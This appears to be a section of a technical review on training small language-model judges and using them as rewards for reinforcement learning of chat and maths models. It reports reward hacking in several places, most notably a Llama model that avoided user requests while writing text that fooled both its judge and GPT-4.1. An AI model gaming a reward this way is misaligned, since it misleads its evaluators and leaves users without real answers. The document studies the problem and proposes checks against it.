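The small judges came from Qwen3 models and rated answers from 0 to 9. Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned through SFT to output the score alone. Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the large model's reasoning and scores, then trained online with GRPO. Their reward for a score *ŝ* when the large model had given *s* was:

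$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

An error of one point reduced the reward by 0.01, and an error of nine points removed all of it. Invalid scores received a reward of −1. The online stage mostly improved formatting, reducing malformed outputs from 5–10% to below 1%.

The researchers then used the judges to train three chat models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct) for up to 1,200 steps, and scored the chat models on 1,000 new prompts. The table also includes judges trained with GRPO alone and a judge that received evaluation criteria written by the large model. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, where 100 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

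| Judge | Agreement with large model | Chat models' scores from large model |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell as training continued |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria | 89.7 | Fell as training continued |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | Rose to high levels |
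| 8B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 89.3 | Rose to high levels |

Agreement did not predict the outcome. The two 4B judges differed by less than one point in agreement, but only one led to high scores from the large model. The 14B judge with criteria had the highest agreement in the table but failed.

Nearly all the chat models eventually received close to the maximum score from the judge that trained them. With non-reasoning judges, this was reward hacking, since the large model's scores for the same chat models fell at the same time. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty on the chat model.

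The large model's high scores did not mean the answers were better. Liu, Yu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from a Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge. The Llama model consistently avoided the user's request and wrote text that got undeserved high scores from the judge. The large model also gave undeserved high scores, even after the researchers changed its instructions to target this behaviour.

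The same outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark of chat prompts, where GPT-4.1 compared them with another model's answers. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A Llama model trained with a pairwise 8B reasoning judge also produced misleading outputs, and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the large model's reasoning to be effective under the large model's evaluation. The small judges may instead have copied the large model's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so that text that fooled them also fooled the large model. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and the outputs make it hard to count the high scores as a success for reasoning judges.

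### Choosing an independent scorer

A different language model may not be an independent scorer, since GPT-4.1 overrated outputs that emerged from optimisation against a Qwen3 judge. When a task has a known answer, scoring against that answer avoids this problem. For open-ended tasks, people should read a sample of the outputs, especially those with the highest rewards.

Rule-based checkers also make mistakes. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) examined 168 cases in which a widely used mathematics checker and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether an answer was correct. Human labels matched o3's verdict in 94% of them. The problems had complex answers, such as matrices and piecewise functions, for which a program can fail to recognise that two forms are equivalent.

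Agnihotri and Kapoor scored their mathematics model against known answers and compared the judge's rewards with two controls. The model reached 76.8% on MATH500 with the judge's rewards and 76.9% with rewards from the answer key, while random rewards added only 0.65 points to its starting score. This is good evidence that the judge's rewards caused the improvement. When trained only on hard problems, the model reached 74.1% with the judge's rewards and 75.3% with the answer key, a difference that was not statistically significant.

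Their 100 training steps, with 25,600 answers in total, may have been too few to reveal reward hacking. In the experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the sudden rise in scores came after about 700 to 1,000 steps of at least 1,024 answers each, which is at least 28 times as many answers. A short test can therefore end before the model learns to exploit the judge.

### J1 as a reward model

*RLLM* (Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues) used the J1 recipe to train a judge from Qwen3-32B, then used that judge to train Qwen3-1.7B. To produce training data for the judge, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems, and gpt-oss-120b labelled each answer correct or incorrect. The judge was trained on 18,774 of these answers and received a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the label.

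They compared this judge with a rule-based checker when reference answers were available, and with an 8B scalar reward model when they were not. The scores are the small model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training problems | Reference answers | Alternative reward | J1 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Yes | 39.6 (checker) | 40.9 |
| Hard to check | Yes | 35.7 (checker) | 43.2 |
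| Easy to check | No | 37.3 (scalar reward model) | 41.2 |
| Hard to check | No | 36.0 (scalar reward model) | 43.4 |

The judge beat the checker by only 1.3 points on easily checked problems but by 7.5 points on the rest, where a program cannot reliably compare the final answers. The judge did at least as well without reference answers as with them.

The comparison with the scalar reward model does not isolate the value of reasoning, because the judge was also four times as large and had trained on answers from the same small model that it later rewarded. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues found that both differences mattered. Judges trained on another model's answers gave less useful rewards, and the judge had to be substantially more capable than the model it rewarded. Developers should therefore test a judge on answers from the model that it will reward.

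On open-ended tasks, the J1 judge also led the scalar reward model, with win rates of 49.2% compared with 47.2% on AlpacaEval and 14.7% compared with 8.5% on Arena-Hard creative writing. These benchmarks rely on language model judges, so their results are weaker evidence than the mathematics scores.

### Reward ties and the cost of judging

Before a long training run, developers can check whether the judge gives different rewards to different answers. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* measures this with the tie rate, which is the share of answer pairs within a group that receive the same reward, and the uniformity rate, which is the share of groups in which all answers receive the same reward.

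Suppose a judge gives six of eight answers a 7 and the other two an 8. Of the 28 possible pairs, 16 are tied, a tie rate of 57%. The scores vary, so GRPO can still use the group for training, but the six answers that scored 7 all receive the same reward.

Liu, Yu and colleagues reduced ties by using the judge's expected score instead of its single chosen score. If the judge gives one answer a 60% probability of scoring 7 and a 40% probability of scoring 8, the reward is 7.4. Another answer with 90% on 7 and 10% on 8 gets 7.1, whereas the two would tie at 7 if the reward were the most probable score.

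Pairwise judges avoid some ties but need more evaluations. For eight answers, a pointwise judge makes 8 evaluations, while a pairwise judge that compares every pair in both orders makes 56. *RLLM* describes a method that needs only 14, because it compares one randomly chosen answer with each of the others in both orders. In experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise one.

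Even with a pointwise judge, their full training run took about 120 hours on 64 A100 GPUs, 32 for the chat model and 32 for the reasoning judge. That is about 7,680 GPU-hours, at least five times what it took to train the judge. Mixing reward sources can lengthen training further, as it did for Raj and colleagues' Indic chat model, where resampling more than doubled the time per step.

### The missing comparison between training routes

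None of these studies used both a DPO-trained judge and an online-trained judge to train the same model. Liu, Yu and colleagues came closest, but they trained both of their reasoning judges with GRPO and varied only the imitation stage. The "on-policy" and "off-policy" judges in *RLLM* differ in which model wrote the answers they learned to evaluate, not in whether they trained on freshly sampled traces of their own.

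A direct test would compare two judges trained from the same base model on the same preference pairs, one with DPO and one with GRPO. Each judge would supply the rewards for training its own copy of another model for at least 1,000 steps, with several random seeds. The developers would score the trained models' outputs against known answers where possible and have people read a sample of the rest without knowing which judge had supplied the rewards.
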